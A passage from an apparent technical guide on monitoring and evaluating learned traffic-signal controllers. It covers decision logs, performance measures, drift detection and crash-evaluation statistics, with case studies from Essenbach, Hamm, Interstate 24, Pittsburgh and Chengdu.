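| Field | Record for 08:15:14.0 | What it helps to establish |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs | Three cars approaching on the main road, six queuing on the side road, one pedestrian waiting; newest reading 0.3 seconds old | Whether a bad decision came from bad data |
| Proposed action | Keep the main road green | What the policy would have done without masks or guards |
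| Final action | End the main road's green | What happened on the street |
| Intervention | Guard: 70-second maximum wait for pedestrians | Which rule or person changed the action |
| Mode | Learned control | Whether the learned controller, the fallback plan or an operator was in charge |
| Version | Model 4.2, limits 7, settings 12 | Whether the authority approved this release |
| Faults | Camera 2 has sent no image since 08:12:40 | Which inputs to distrust |

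If the yellow and all-red intervals take six seconds, the main road's green ended almost as late as it could without delaying the walk signal. An engineer who saw only the event log would assume that the learned controller ended the green to serve the pedestrian. The decision log shows that the controller would have kept the main road green, but a fixed rule overrode it.

The two logs must use the same clock, because an error of two seconds could make a guard's correction appear to come after the signal change it caused. Storage costs little, since three years of records from fifty junctions would fit on one ordinary disk. At one decision every five seconds, each junction would produce 17,280 records a day, and at 500 bytes per record the total would be about 470 gigabytes.

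Missing records should trigger a separate alarm. A controller that has lost its data link reports no split failures, and a poorly written program may record this as zero failures for the day. The National Academies' review describes a useful check from Indiana, which compares whether a controller responds to a test message with whether its data has arrived. A controller that responds but sends no data probably has a configuration error, while one that does neither is offline.

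### What each measure misses

FHWA arranges signal operations in five layers, with basic local control at the bottom, then detection, communication, coordination, and advanced functions such as adaptive control. Each layer depends on those below it. An engineer should therefore rule out a broken detector or data link before attributing a month of poor performance to the learned policy.

| Measure | Calculation | What it misses | Who should read it |
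|---|---|---|---|
| Split failures | Failed greens ÷ all greens, for each movement | Movements that get no green | Signal engineer, monthly |
| Arrivals on green | Vehicles arriving on green ÷ all arriving vehicles | Pedestrians, and how long the others waited | Signal engineer, monthly |
| Average delay | Sum of (actual travel time − unobstructed travel time) ÷ vehicles | Who gained and who lost | Signal engineer, monthly; managers, yearly |
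| Longest wait | Largest gap between a request and its green | How many people waited that long, and anyone the detectors missed | Control-centre operator, daily |
| Pedestrian delay | Start of walk − first request | People who don't press the button, or who give up | Signal engineer, monthly; managers, yearly |
| Entries on red | Vehicles entering on red ÷ all vehicles × 1,000 | Pedestrians crossing on red | Signal engineer, monthly; road-safety staff, yearly |
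| Override rate | Decisions changed by guards or people ÷ all decisions | Bad choices within the limits | Signal engineer, monthly |
| Time on the fallback plan | Hours on the plan ÷ all hours | Why the junction switched | Control-centre operator, daily; managers, yearly |
| Detector health | Working detector-hours ÷ all detector-hours | A working detector that miscounts | Maintenance technician, daily |
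| Drift | Distance between present inputs and those in the approved tests | Changes that no sensor records | Signal engineer, monthly; outside evaluator, yearly |

A count of split failures can make a neglected road look well served. If a controller holds a side road on red for four minutes, no split failures can occur there in that time because the road gets no green. A controller that gives the same road short, frequent greens may produce many split failures even though nobody waits long. Engineers should read the count together with the longest wait, which reveals the neglect.

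A controller can raise the share of vehicles arriving on green simply by keeping the main road green for longer. Engineers correct for this with the platoon ratio, which divides that share by the share of time the light is green. A regional dashboard from Georgia, reproduced by the National Academies, shows 69.8 per cent of vehicles arriving on green and a "progression ratio" of 1.06, apparently the same statistic as the platoon ratio. If so, the lights were green about 66 per cent of the time, and random arrivals would have done nearly as well. The dashboard also puts detector uptime at 84.6 per cent, which makes its other figures less certain.

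Delay is hard to measure from signal logs because a detector registers a vehicle only when the vehicle reaches it. If the queue extends beyond the last detector, the log leaves out part of the wait. Vehicle-tracking data or timed test drives can supply the missing part.

Pedestrian delay has a different bias. The National Academies treat it as an upper bound, because it measures the wait of the first person to press the button, and anyone who arrives later waits less. Button data don't show how many people arrive later, since a whole school class may cross on one press. But researchers in Utah used a year of data from 90 junctions to estimate pedestrian numbers from button presses with fairly small errors, so an authority can make a reasonable estimate. The event log also records no pedestrian request if the walk signal runs automatically, so a change to automatic service can leave this measure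 without data while people keep waiting. In its slides for a junction safety project, *Abschlussveranstaltung "Local Traffic Safety Analyzer"* (2026), the German Aerospace Center (DLR) lists long waits and missing or purely manual detection of pedestrians among the weaknesses of current signal control.

Vehicles entering the junction on red can be a sign that drivers have lost patience. Software counts an entry when a vehicle reaches and leaves the stop-line detector after the red has started, though the count may include legal turns on red. In one study that the National Academies summarise, engineers raised a side street's green time from 20 to 24 per cent of the cycle, and red-light running fell by about 34 per cent. A learned controller that cuts a side street's green time could have the opposite effect, and operators might see it in the monthly figures long before a crash revealed it.

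The override rate needs a separate figure for each rule, as the Interstate 24 results showed, and detector health needs one for each detector. Utah's software has "watchdog" alerts for suspicious patterns, such as a green that keeps running to its maximum length at quiet times, which suggests a detector is stuck on. This alert may not work on a learned controller that ends its greens for other reasons. Comparing each detector with a neighbouring one or a camera is a safer check. Detector repairs can be worth far more than they cost. On one Indiana road, replacing seven detector amplifiers saved road users an estimated $900,000.

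### Detecting drift

*Implementation of Automated Traffic Signal Performance Measures* points out that performance measures can also show that traffic has moved beyond the conditions a signal controller was designed for. But by the time they do, people may already be waiting longer. Comparing the controller's inputs with those from its approved tests can give an earlier warning.

The Wasserstein distance, which the Interstate 24 researchers used to compare simulation with reality, can also measure how much current readings differ from those in the approved test. For two equally large sets of readings, an engineer sorts each set, subtracts the values in matching positions, and averages the differences, ignoring their signs. Suppose the side-road queues in the approved test were 4, 5, 6, 8 and 12 vehicles, and this month's are 5, 7, 9, 14 and 20. The differences are 1, 2, 3, 6 and 8, so the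 distance is 4 vehicles. Real sets would have thousands of readings from the same hours and weekdays. The engineer should also calculate the distance between ordinary months, because 4 is alarming only if the usual value is about 1.

Current traffic should always be compared with traffic in the approved test. If traffic grows by 2 per cent a month, an alarm set at 5 per cent above the previous month will never go off, even though traffic will be 27 per cent heavier after a year.

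To find out what caused a large distance, the engineer can first replay an old recording. If the decisions differ from the original ones, the controller or its settings have changed. If they match, the engineer can check the sensors with a temporary camera or a manual count. If the sensors are accurate, the traffic itself has changed, and the authority has to decide whether the old tests still cover it. Drivers can also start behaving differently while the inputs stay the same, so the authority still needs the performance measures.

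### An average that hides two losses

Suppose that, over one hour at a junction, a new controller saves 1,800 main-road vehicles 6 seconds each but delays 200 side-road vehicles by 30 seconds each and 120 pedestrians by 20 seconds each. The main-road vehicles save 10,800 seconds in total and the other two groups lose 8,400, so the net saving is 2,400 seconds. A vendor that counted only vehicles could report a saving of 4,800 seconds, twice the net figure.

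A report by group shows what happened. The limits here are illustrative.

| Group | Number | Change in average delay | Change in total delay | Agreed limit on average | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main-road vehicles | 1,800 | −6 s | −10,800 s | +10 s | Within limit |
| Side-road vehicles | 200 | +30 s | +6,000 s | +10 s | Alarm |
| Pedestrians | 120 | +20 s | +2,400 s | +5 s | Alarm |
| Everyone | 2,120 | −1.1 s | −2,400 s | None | Hides both alarms |

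Even this table can hide long waits for some drivers, because each row is also an average. The side road's extra 6,000 seconds could mean 30 seconds for each of 200 drivers, or five minutes for 20 drivers and nothing for the other 180. The report therefore also needs the longest wait in each group and the wait that only one person in twenty exceeds.

The result also depends on whether delay is counted per vehicle or per person. If two of the side-road vehicles were buses with 41 people each, and every other vehicle held one person, the 80 extra people would add 2,400 seconds of delay, which would erase the overall gain.

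An authority might still accept this trade on a road with urgent congestion, but it should look at the side-road and pedestrian figures before deciding. A scorecard in the National Academies' review avoids the problem differently, by grading a road separately on communication, detectors, capacity, progression and safety, and using the lowest grade as the overall one. An authority could do the same with groups of road users, so that a large gain for drivers couldn't cancel out a failing grade for pedestrians.

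### Essenbach: long reds on the side roads

In April 2024 Bavaria's transport minister presented a "traffic light of the future" at a junction in Essenbach, near Landshut. The ministry (Bayerisches Staatsministerium für Wohnen, Bau und Verkehr) put the cost at about 100,000 euros and promised safer roads and better traffic flow. Wessels (2024) began a newspaper report with the improvement in flow. Another newspaper report, *„Ampel der Zukunft“ in Betrieb genommen* (2024), stated that artificial intelligence now controlled the traffic.

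Three months later, drivers complained at the town hall that the lights on the side roads stayed red even when nothing was coming on the other road. According to heise online's *AI traffic lights in Essenbach annoy drivers*, one resident allowed extra time for every journey or took a shortcut around the junction. Stephan Stroh, the head of traffic management at the state building directorate, replied that the signal worked as intended. He said its main purpose was to keep pedestrians, cyclists and emergency vehicles safe, not to get cars across quickly, and he asked for patience while the AI learned.

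Stroh added that full AI control was technically possible but had no legal basis yet, so the signal ran on predefined programs. The authority's account on the European Road Safety Charter website supports this. An AI camera detects pedestrians, requests a green for them and extends it for slow walkers. Radar extends the green for cyclists, fire engines can request priority, and a warning light flashes when a turning vehicle might hit someone. The Essenbach signal was therefore not a learned controller in the full sense, and the residents may have been blaming AI for an ordinary signal program.

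The request for patience is hard to reconcile with this, because a predefined program doesn't learn and the authority reported that training the detection system had taken about a month. It is unclear what was still learning in July.

The authority planned to continue its evaluation until August 2025, with sensor tests, test drives, crash records and a public survey. Its description of the evaluation doesn't mention waiting times on the side roads, so even the full evaluation might not have addressed the complaint. The authority doesn't appear to have published any results. *Intelligentes Verkehrsmanagement in Bayern* (Stroh, 2025), a May 2025 presentation on Bavarian traffic management, contains none, though its last slide lists a first place in the 2024 Excellence in Road Safety Awards, possibly for this project.

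A measure of "empty red" could have settled the factual part of the dispute. It would count the seconds a car waits on red while the detectors register nobody on any conflicting movement and no minimum green or clearance time is running. The log would also have to record what caused each red. If most empty reds followed a pedestrian request that nobody used, the camera was probably registering bystanders as people who wanted to cross. If they followed bicycle extensions, the priority settings gave bicycles too much priority. If there had been no request, the conventional part of the system was at fault. Staff could check a sample on video, because a detector that misses cyclists would make a red look empty when it wasn't.

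The authority would also have needed figures from before the installation and traffic counts on the shortcuts. Drivers who dislike the signal may take a shortcut to avoid the junction, and the figures can improve because those drivers no longer add to its delay.

Nobody could decide from logs alone whether drivers should wait longer so that pedestrians are safer. The authority could have published its decision to put pedestrian safety ahead of shorter waits, along with a maximum wait for the side roads, before it switched the signal on. Instead, drivers heard about better traffic flow in April and didn't learn until July that it wasn't the main goal.

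### Hamm: an afternoon without AI

Hamm, in western Germany, has used AI at the junction of Heßlerstraße and Marker Allee since July 2023. Cameras detect cyclists and pedestrians early, and the system calculates when they will arrive so it can give them a green light first. According to the insurer ERGO, the system recognises a cyclist 70 metres away and extends the green for groups such as school classes.

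The city was largely satisfied until the following spring. In the autumn of 2024, drivers began to complain of long tailbacks in the evening rush. heise online's *AI traffic lights in Hamm to work without AI in the afternoon* reports that the city decided to suspend the AI from 15:30 to 17:30 and run a conventional program instead. Officials said the problem was smaller in the morning. They suspected that roadworks in the city centre had diverted traffic to the junction. They planned to restore the AI in the afternoon after the roadworks ended and they had run new tests. The city doesn't appear to have announced a restart or published test results.

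In *KI im Straßenverkehr*, an article in a magazine of Germany's statutory accident insurers, Frank (2025) treats the roadworks as the established cause and writes that the AI couldn't adapt to the new conditions. That would be a clear case of drift, but the city had only suspected that the roadworks were the cause. The AI's priority for cyclists could also have taken too much green time from cars, or a camera could have detected cyclists who weren't there. Hamm's second AI signal, at a pedestrian crossing, had at first shown cars a continuous red with no pedestrians in sight.

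The roadworks and the AI could also have caused the tailbacks together. In an invented example, an approach can discharge 1,800 cars an hour while its light is green. The conventional program gives it 30 seconds of green in a 90-second cycle, enough for 600 cars an hour. The AI gives priority to cyclists and cuts the green to 25 seconds, enough for 500. When 450 cars arrive each hour, no lasting queue forms under either system. If a diversion raises the number to 550, the conventional program can still serve them all, but under the AI the queue grows by 50 cars an hour, reaching 100 by the end of a two-hour peak. A system could therefore run well for a year and then fail after a modest change in traffic.

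The city could have distinguished these explanations with three sets of records. Traffic counts from before and during the roadworks would have shown whether demand had grown. Split failures and green times for each approach would have shown whether cars had lost capacity. A log of every cyclist and pedestrian request, checked against a few hours of video, would have revealed false detections. The city could then have alternated the AI and the conventional program on similar weekdays while the roadworks continued. Switching the AI off once and waiting for the roadworks to end makes it much harder to separate the effects of the AI from those of the roadworks.

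ERGO reports that the system records road users only briefly and stores nothing. If it doesn't store their requests either, nobody can reconstruct what the AI was responding to during the tailbacks. The city could log requests without keeping images. An entry recording that a cyclist request at 16:04:12.3 extended a green by six seconds would not ordinarily identify anyone, though an authority should still have its data-protection officer check the format.

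Suspending the AI during the hardest two hours of the day also raises its later average, even if the AI hasn't improved. The monthly report should therefore include the hours on the fallback plan and show results for the whole day alongside those for the AI alone.

Monitoring may also be weakest just after a system is switched on. When Bocholt switched on an AI signal in April 2024, the city announced a learning period of four to six weeks during which the system couldn't detect queues (Stadt Bocholt, *Start der Lernphase für KI-Ampel an der Uhlandstraße*, 2024). It warned residents about possible delays, and Essenbach would have done well to do the same. A temporary camera or daily staff visits could monitor the queues during the learning period.

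### A one-page monthly report

Engineers will soon stop reading a report with too many alarms. If a monthly report covered ten measures at each of 50 junctions, and ordinary variation crossed each threshold 5 per cent of the time, it would contain about 25 false alarms. Raising an alarm only after two bad months in a row would cut this to about one a month, if the months were independent. That delay is reasonable for arrivals on green, but an excessive wait or a failed detector needs attention the same day.

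A published recommendation is a better basis for an alarm threshold than a round number. FGSV, which publishes Germany's traffic signal guidelines, recommends that pedestrians and cyclists wait at most 55 seconds in total to cross a whole junction, according to a council question answered by Stadt Karlsruhe. A 55-second threshold would have triggered an alarm for the pedestrian in the sample log, who waited 69.8 seconds.

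Complaints belong in the report because they can reveal problems that no sensor records. In March 2026 a member of Berlin's parliament asked whether, when and why the signal timing had changed at a junction beside a school, and how long pedestrians now had to wait there (Senat von Berlin, *Veränderung der Ampelschaltung Schnellerstraße Ecke Hasselwerderstraße in Berlin-Niederschöneweide*, 2026). An engineer with the report below and the register of changes could answer such questions in a few minutes.

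The thresholds in this template are illustrative. "Baseline" means the same hours and season before installation, except for corrections and drift, where it means the approved tests.

> Junction and month:
>
> Model, limits and settings in use, with dates of any change:
>
> Hours under learned control, on the fallback plan and under manual control:
>
> Roadworks, events or unusual weather:

| Line | What to enter | Alarm threshold (illustrative) | First check |
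|---|---|---|---|
| Records | Share of expected log lines received | Below 98% | Data link; mark affected days as missing |
| Detectors | Working hours of each detector | Any detector out for 24 hours | Repair, and what the controller received meanwhile |
| Main-road drivers | Number, average delay, longest wait | Average up 10 s on baseline | Traffic counts |
| Side-road drivers | The same, for each side road | Average up 10 s, or any wait above 120 s | Decision log for the longest waits |
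| Pedestrians | The same, for each crossing | Average up 5 s, or any wait above 55 s | Requests, and video of a sample |
| Cyclists | The same, where detectors can identify them | Average up 5 s, or any wait above 55 s | Missed or false detections |
| Buses | Number, average delay, passengers if known | Average up 10 s | Priority requests and responses |
| Split failures | Share of greens, for each movement | Above 10% and twice the baseline, two months running | Green times and demand |
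| Arrivals on green | Share and platoon ratio, for each approach | Platoon ratio down 0.1, two months running | Timing at neighbouring junctions |
| Entries on red | Number per 1,000 vehicles, for each approach | 50% above baseline | Waits on the same approach |
| Corrections | Override rate for each guard and for operators | Twice the baseline for the same hours | Changes to rules, sensors or model |
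| Fallback plan | Hours and reason for each switch | More than 8 hours, or any unexplained switch | Fault log |
| Drift | Distance from the approved test inputs | Above the largest distance between ordinary months | Replay, then sensors, then traffic |
| Complaints | Number, place and subject | Three about one movement | Log for the times reported |

> Alarms still open from last month:
>
> Decision (continue, investigate or return to the fallback plan) and reason:
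>
> Engineer's name and date:

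## Checking claims that the controller makes roads safer or faster

A monthly report can show that waits or crashes have changed, but not that the controller caused the change, because traffic, weather, roadworks and luck affect the same numbers. To credit the controller with a benefit, an evaluator has to estimate what would have happened without it, and a poor estimate can make almost any controller look good.

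### Choosing a fair comparison

The fairest baseline is a well-tuned conventional signal plan, not the old signals. The periods before and after installation should cover the same months. If a city compares May with August, the change in traffic during the school holidays will look like an effect of the controller. The evaluator should also count traffic on the surrounding roads, in case drivers now avoid the junction.

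The choice of junctions can matter even more. In July 2026 新华社 reported that average speed had risen by 4.1 per cent at more than 1,200 Shanghai junctions. In January police had announced a rise of 12.9 per cent at the first 360, so extrapolating from those would have overstated the later figure about threefold. If the first 360 had kept their gain and every junction counted equally, the other 840 or so would have gained only about 0.3 per cent on average. Police may have started where the system could help most, the early gains may have faded, or the two figures may use different baselines.

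Reported gains at individual junctions are even larger. Shanghai Observer reports a 51.2 per cent rise in speed beside Changhai Hospital, but that followed the new tidal lane, which might have worked just as well with ordinary signals. In Dubai, an official quoted in Gulf News' *Easing congestion* put the gain at 37 per cent at the best location and 10 to 20 per cent overall. An authority should ask for the average over every junction that got the controller, including those where it did badly.

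When measuring delay, an authority can avoid many of these problems by switching between the learned controller and the conventional plan on randomly chosen days, as Hamm could have done. Season and roadworks then affect both about equally. If average delay varies from day to day with a standard deviation of 4 seconds, the authority would need about 28 days of each to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a 3-second difference. Drivers take longer than a day to change their routes, so the authority would still need traffic counts on nearby roads to detect diversion.

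### Estimating the crashes that would have happened

Crashes are harder to evaluate because they are rare and because cities tend to act after a bad year. If 100 identical junctions each average 6 crashes a year, about eight of them will have 10 or more in any given year by chance alone. If the city puts a new controller at those eight, their crashes will probably fall to about 6 each the following year, a drop of at least 40 per cent, even if the controller has no effect. Statisticians call this regression to the mean.

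The usual remedy is a method called empirical Bayes, which combines a junction's own record with the record of similar junctions. Here it is for ten junctions that a city chose because each had 30 crashes in three years (the numbers are invented):

1. Predict the crashes at a typical junction with the same layout and traffic, using a formula fitted to many junctions. Suppose the answer is 18 in three years.
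2. Calculate how much weight the prediction deserves: *w* = 1 ÷ (1 + *k* × prediction), where *k* describes how much otherwise similar junctions differ. With *k* = 0.1, *w* is 1 ÷ 2.8, or 0.36.
3. Combine the prediction with the junction's own record: 0.36 × 18 + 0.64 × 30 = 25.7 crashes per junction, or 257 for all ten.
4. Adjust for changes elsewhere. If crashes fell by 5 per cent at comparison junctions without the new controller, the expected number drops to 244.
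5. Divide the crashes that actually happened in the next three years by the expected number. With 225 crashes, the result is 0.92.

Engineers call this result a crash modification factor. A factor of 0.92 means 8 per cent fewer crashes than expected. A simple before-and-after comparison would have shown a 25 per cent fall, from 300 crashes to 225. Even the 8 per cent reduction could be due to chance, because a count of 225 has a standard deviation of about 15.

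Comparison junctions should resemble the treated ones and be far enough away that diverted traffic doesn't reach them. The National Academies' *Crash Modification Factors for Automated Traffic Signal Performance Measures* (2026) used comparison sites to study six main roads in Virginia, Utah and Georgia where engineers had begun managing signals with ATSPM data. The researchers had at least three years of crash data from before the change and one from after it, and they confirmed that road layout and traffic control had otherwise stayed the same. The factors ranged from 0.80 on one Virginia road (20 per cent fewer crashes) to 1.34 on one in Georgia (34 per cent more), so a study of only one road could have been misleading. These roads got a monitoring tool, not a learned controller, and the results probably depended heavily on what engineers did with it.

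### How many crashes an evaluation needs

Suppose an authority wants an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real 20 per cent fall in crashes, and accepts a 5 per cent risk of finding a difference when nothing has changed. If *a* is the yearly number of crashes before and *b* the number after, the years of data it needs on each side are roughly

(1.96 + 0.84)² × (*a* + *b*) ÷ (*a* − *b*)²

The numbers 1.96 and 0.84 come from the normal distribution and correspond to the 5 per cent and the 80 per cent. For one junction with 6 crashes a year, *b* is 4.8, and the formula gives about 59 years before and another 59 after. Pooling junctions makes the task feasible:

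| Real fall in crashes | Years on each side, 1 junction | Years on each side, 25 junctions | Years on each side, 100 junctions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 248 | 9.9 | 2.5 |
| 20% | 59 | 2.4 | 0.6 |
| 30% | 25 | 1.0 | 0.2 |
| 50% | 8 | 0.3 | 0.1 |

Periods shorter than a year would still need rounding up to cover every season.

The calculation assumes that crashes follow a Poisson distribution, meaning they happen independently of each other at a steady average rate. A junction averaging 6 a year would then have between 2 and 11 in about 96 per cent of years. Real crashes vary more, because ice or a long diversion affects many of them at once, so the table gives minimum times. Crash counts at comparison junctions also vary randomly, so detecting a 20 per cent fall takes about 4.5 years instead of 2.4 when 25 of them are added to the 25 treated junctions.

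An authority therefore can't learn much about crashes from a one-junction pilot. If the junction in the planned 12-month trial at Petrie normally had 6 crashes a year, and the new controller prevented them all, a comparison with the previous year would still have only about a 55 per cent chance of reaching statistical significance.

### Near misses and other substitutes

Evaluators who can't wait that long count more frequent events instead. If a camera records 20 near misses a day, the same formula gives about 18 days on each side to detect a 20 per cent fall. But this helps judge safety only if near misses rise and fall with crashes, and the ratio between them can change with the controller.

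The type of near miss also matters, because the total could fall while the risk of injury rose. The Federal Highway Administration has studied how signal timing affects rear-end, angle and lane-change conflicts. In an angle conflict, vehicles cross each other's path. A controller could reduce rear-end conflicts by stopping fewer cars, but increase the more dangerous angle conflicts.

Signal logs provide other substitutes for crash counts. The National Academies researchers compared log data with crash records at 109 approaches to 42 junctions. Approaches had more crashes where split failures were more frequent, where more vehicles entered on yellow, and where drivers turning left found fewer gaps in oncoming traffic. They had fewer where more vehicles arrived on green. According to the fitted formula, an approach with a platoon ratio of 1.1 has about 19 per cent fewer fatal and injury crashes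 than one with a ratio of 1.0. But the study compared different approaches rather than following the same ones through a change. Well-coordinated junctions may be safer for other reasons, so raising the ratio might not cut crashes by the full 19 per cent.

Approaches with more entries on red had lower crash rates, the opposite of the expected result. The researchers attribute this partly to detectors that couldn't exclude legal right turns on red. An authority told of a large fall in red-light running should therefore ask how the sensors distinguish illegal entries from legal turns.

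The National Academies' *Evaluating the Safety Effects of Automated Traffic Signal Performance Measures* (2026) comes with a spreadsheet that converts changes in these measures into an estimated change in crashes. It is a sensible planning tool, but a vendor could also use it to calculate a crash reduction without looking at any crashes on the road in question. Substitutes for crash data work better as warnings, because a sudden increase is a good reason to investigate, while a decrease is only weak evidence that fewer people will get hurt.

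### Interstate 24: better warnings, uncertain crash savings

The speed-limit system near Nashville has the most detailed published results of any learned road controller. Zhang and colleagues, who developed it, give four headline figures, but the first two answer a different question from the last two:

| Headline | Figures behind it | What the researchers compared |
|---|---|---|
| Correct warnings 88.6% of the time | 88.6% against 74.4% | Learned policy against the latest rule-based algorithm |
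| Response delay to unexpected congestion down 75% | Under 1 minute against 2.15 minutes, on average | Learned policy against the rule-based algorithm |
| Crash rate down 26% | With reduced limits: 18.4 to 15.8 a month; without: 23.6 to 26.5 | A year with variable speed limits against the year before them |
| Secondary crashes down 50% | 7.2 to 3.6 a month | The same two years |

The warning result is good evidence for the learned policy. Both algorithms ran at the same time on the same traffic, with the rule-based one in open loop, and both were checked against detailed camera tracking. The learned policy missed 11.4 per cent of warnings, compared with 25.6 per cent for the rule-based algorithm. Only 1.6 per cent of the learned policy's warnings were false, compared with 1.7 per cent for the older algorithm, so it didn't reduce missed warnings by showing 30 mph indiscriminately.

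The test covered only seven westbound gantries on 15 weekday mornings. It also counted every simulated car that dropped below 30 mph before the next sign, including cars already crawling in the queue. A driver arriving at the back of the queue at 65 mph needs the warning far more, so scoring those drivers separately would give a better measure of safety. Better sensors would also help, as the same policy gave correct warnings 94.0 per cent of the time when the researchers used camera data. They didn't test the rule-based algorithm with that data, so it is unclear how much better sensors would have reduced its disadvantage.

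The 75 per cent cut in response delay is about a minute and a half. That could matter a lot on a motorway, where a queue can grow quickly. However, the researchers marked the start of each event by hand on diagrams made from the same radar data that the policy uses. If the radar detected a queue late, the measured delay would be shorter than the true delay.

The crash figures can't isolate the effect of the learned policy. Variable speed limits started on 20 June 2023 under the rule-based algorithm, and the learned policy took over on 8 March 2024. The learned policy therefore set the limits for only about 104 of the 366 days in the "after" year, or 28 per cent. Zhang and colleagues combined the data from both algorithms to get a larger sample and avoid seasonal effects.

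Crashes that happened while the nearest sign showed a reduced limit fell by 14 per cent, and those that happened while it showed the maximum rose by 12 per cent. The researchers appear to have added these two figures to get the headline 26 per cent. If the second group is meant to show what would have happened without the system, the correct calculation is to divide the first group's ratio by the second's, which gives a fall of about 24 per cent.

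That is a small difference, but the combined total for the two groups raises a bigger doubt. It was 42.0 crashes a month before and 42.3 after. Traffic grew by 6.6 per cent, so crashes per vehicle fell by about 5 per cent. The headline result therefore depends on crashes moving from one group to the other, which could happen without any being prevented. For the year before the system existed, the researchers ran old radar data through "the VSL algorithm" to work out when the signs would have shown a reduced limit, but they don't say which version they used. If that version lowered limits more readily than the one that controlled the signs for most of the following year, some crashes in the same conditions would count as "reduced limit" in the first year and "maximum limit" in the second.

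Chance could also explain the fall from 18.4 to 15.8 crashes a month. That is about 221 crashes in one year and 190 in the next, and random variation alone would produce a difference at least that large about one time in eight. Zhang and colleagues suggest that crashes would have risen without the system, as on other roads nearby, but they give no figures for those roads.

Secondary crashes, those that result from an earlier crash, fell from about 86 in one year to 43 in the next, a drop that is much harder to attribute to chance. They are also the kind of crash that early warnings ought to prevent. But the crash analysis doesn't explain how the researchers decided which crashes were secondary, and the wider project includes signs that close blocked lanes, which could also have contributed to the drop. The researchers call all the crash results preliminary.

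The Tennessee Department of Transportation could alternate the learned policy and the old rules week by week to test whether the learned policy prevents more crashes. At about 16 crashes a month with reduced limits, the test would need nearly four years to detect a 20 per cent difference reliably. The department might reasonably refuse to run it, since the old rules miss more than twice as many warnings as the learned policy. In that case, the warning results would remain the best evidence for the learned policy, and its effect on crashes would still be unknown.

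### Pittsburgh: a fast pilot and a slow answer

Surtrac, an AI signal system from Carnegie Mellon University, has a longer record. It plans green lights with a scheduling algorithm rather than a trained policy, so it isn't strictly a learned controller, but the claims made for it are similar. Its developers, Smith, Barlow and colleagues (2013), tested it against the existing signals at nine junctions in Pittsburgh's East Liberty district. They timed drives through the area before and after installation (US Department of Transportation, 2013). Simek (2022) reports in *The future of open city streets could start with smarter traffic lights* that travel time fell by 26 per cent and time spent idling at red lights by 40 per cent.

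Timed drives are a simple and fairly convincing measure, but they cover only cars. Simek reports that pedestrians and cyclists noticed longer waits, because the system's cameras monitored vehicles. A short pilot also can't show whether quicker journeys later attract more traffic, as economists have found with new road capacity. Smith and Barlow later founded a company to sell Surtrac, which is a good reason for someone else to repeat the measurements, though it doesn't make the travel times wrong.

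CMF Clearinghouse's *Install adaptive traffic signal control* (2018), an entry in a US database of crash studies, estimates that Surtrac cuts multi-vehicle injury crashes by 40 per cent (a crash modification factor of 0.6). The estimate rests on nine sites, with 30 crashes before installation and 13 after. The entry lists 18 site-years before and 45 after, which would mean that the raw crash rate fell by 83 per cent. If those two site-year figures were swapped by mistake, the raw rate rose by 8 per cent. The 40 per cent figure is therefore worth checking against the original study before quoting it.

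Larger studies of adaptive signals in Pennsylvania did not find the reduction in crashes that an earlier, smaller study did. *Estimating safety effects of adaptive signal control technology using the Empirical Bayes* (Khattak, Magalotti and Fontaine, 2018) studied Surtrac and a rival product at 41 junctions. It found crash modification factors of 0.87 for all crashes and 0.64 for injury crashes, where a factor below 1 means fewer crashes. *Crash Modification Factors for Adaptive Traffic Signal Control* (Tang, Gayah and Donnell, 2020) used data from across the state and estimated a factor of 1.078 for all crashes, which was not a statistically significant change. *Updated CMFs for Adaptive Traffic Signals in Pennsylvania* (Gayah and Donnell, 2022) put the factor at 1.036. *Comparison of safety effect estimates from propensity scores-potential outcomes framework* (2024) applied empirical Bayes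 and a second statistical method to 338 junctions. It found slightly more crashes than expected with both methods, though some of the increases weren't significant.

The later studies average their results over many sites, so they don't prove that Surtrac failed to prevent crashes in East Liberty, but they do make a 40 per cent cut a poor forecast for another city. Tang and colleagues also estimated a 14.2 per cent rise in angle crashes and a 0.9 per cent fall in rear-end crashes. Neither change was statistically significant, but if the rise in angle crashes is real, an evaluator counting only rear-end near misses, as Al Rafi and colleagues did in simulation, would have missed it.

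These differences matter for budgets as well as safety. Avelar, Park and colleagues (2021), in *Developing Crash Modification Factors for Adaptive Signal Control Technologies*, estimated that adaptive signals return about $66 for every dollar spent if they cut crashes by 13.3 per cent, and about $25 if they don't affect crashes. More than half of the $66 return therefore depends on a crash reduction that the Pennsylvania results don't support.

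Pennsylvania's adaptive-signal evaluation is also easier to check than most. PennDOT, the state's transport department, sponsored it, and its public repository names the method and lists the data sources. Outsiders can't reproduce the Interstate 24 team's crash results from the code and data it published.

### Chengdu and other recent claims

Police in Chengdu, China, announced in February 2025 that AI signals on the 3.1-kilometre Machao Road corridor had cut the accident rate by 33.8 per cent, raised speeds by up to 22 per cent and shortened queues by about 200 metres. The OECD's *AI-Powered Traffic Lights Slash Congestion and Accidents in Chengdu*, a machine-written summary of Chinese press reports, gives no baseline period, number of crashes or comparison road.

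If the police compared simple counts over equal periods, a 33.8 per cent fall means there were at least 65 crashes before and 43 after. Chance alone would rarely produce such a fall. But if the police chose the road after an unusually bad period, regression to the mean could explain much of it. The police could largely settle this by publishing monthly crash counts over several years for this road and a few similar ones.

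American claims from 2026 mostly concern delay. NoTraffic's *Missouri City Cuts Corridor Delay as Traffic Surges 15%*, a vendor's page about 16 signals in Texas, reports 10.3 per cent less delay and 45 per cent less red-light running. City staff ran their own check using timed drives on paired Tuesdays. This is better evidence than the vendor's sensors alone, but the city is the vendor's customer, and timed drives along the main road don't measure waits on side roads.

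A result published by a government department isn't necessarily independent. The US Department of Transportation summarises other people's findings in the three entries discussed here, all from the same collection, so a buyer has to look up who took the measurements and where. *A Real-Time AI-Assisted Traffic Signal Control System in San Anselmo, California* (2026) reports about 30 per cent less time in traffic, measured at one junction. *Pilot Deployment of a GPS Data-Informed Traffic Signal System in Michigan* (2026) reports up to 30 per cent less delay for a system that University of Michigan researchers designed. The third entry (2026) describes a signal controller that researchers had tested only in simulation, partly on a model of 12 junctions in Toronto.

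No evaluation from 2025 or 2026 appears to combine a learned signal controller on real streets, crash records, comparison junctions, and evaluators with no stake in the product. Stevanovic, Kergaye and Haigwood (2011), in *Assessment of Surrogate Safety Benefits of an Adaptive Traffic Control System*, complained that evaluators of adaptive signals rarely investigated safety. A city that plans to install learned control at 50 similar junctions could run such a study by installing it first at 25 chosen by lottery, leaving the rest on well-tuned conventional signals, and having a university publish the crash counts for both groups. The lottery would largely remove regression to the mean as an explanation for any difference between the groups, but the second group would have to wait about four and a half years for its new controllers.

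## Reporting, investigating and paying for failures

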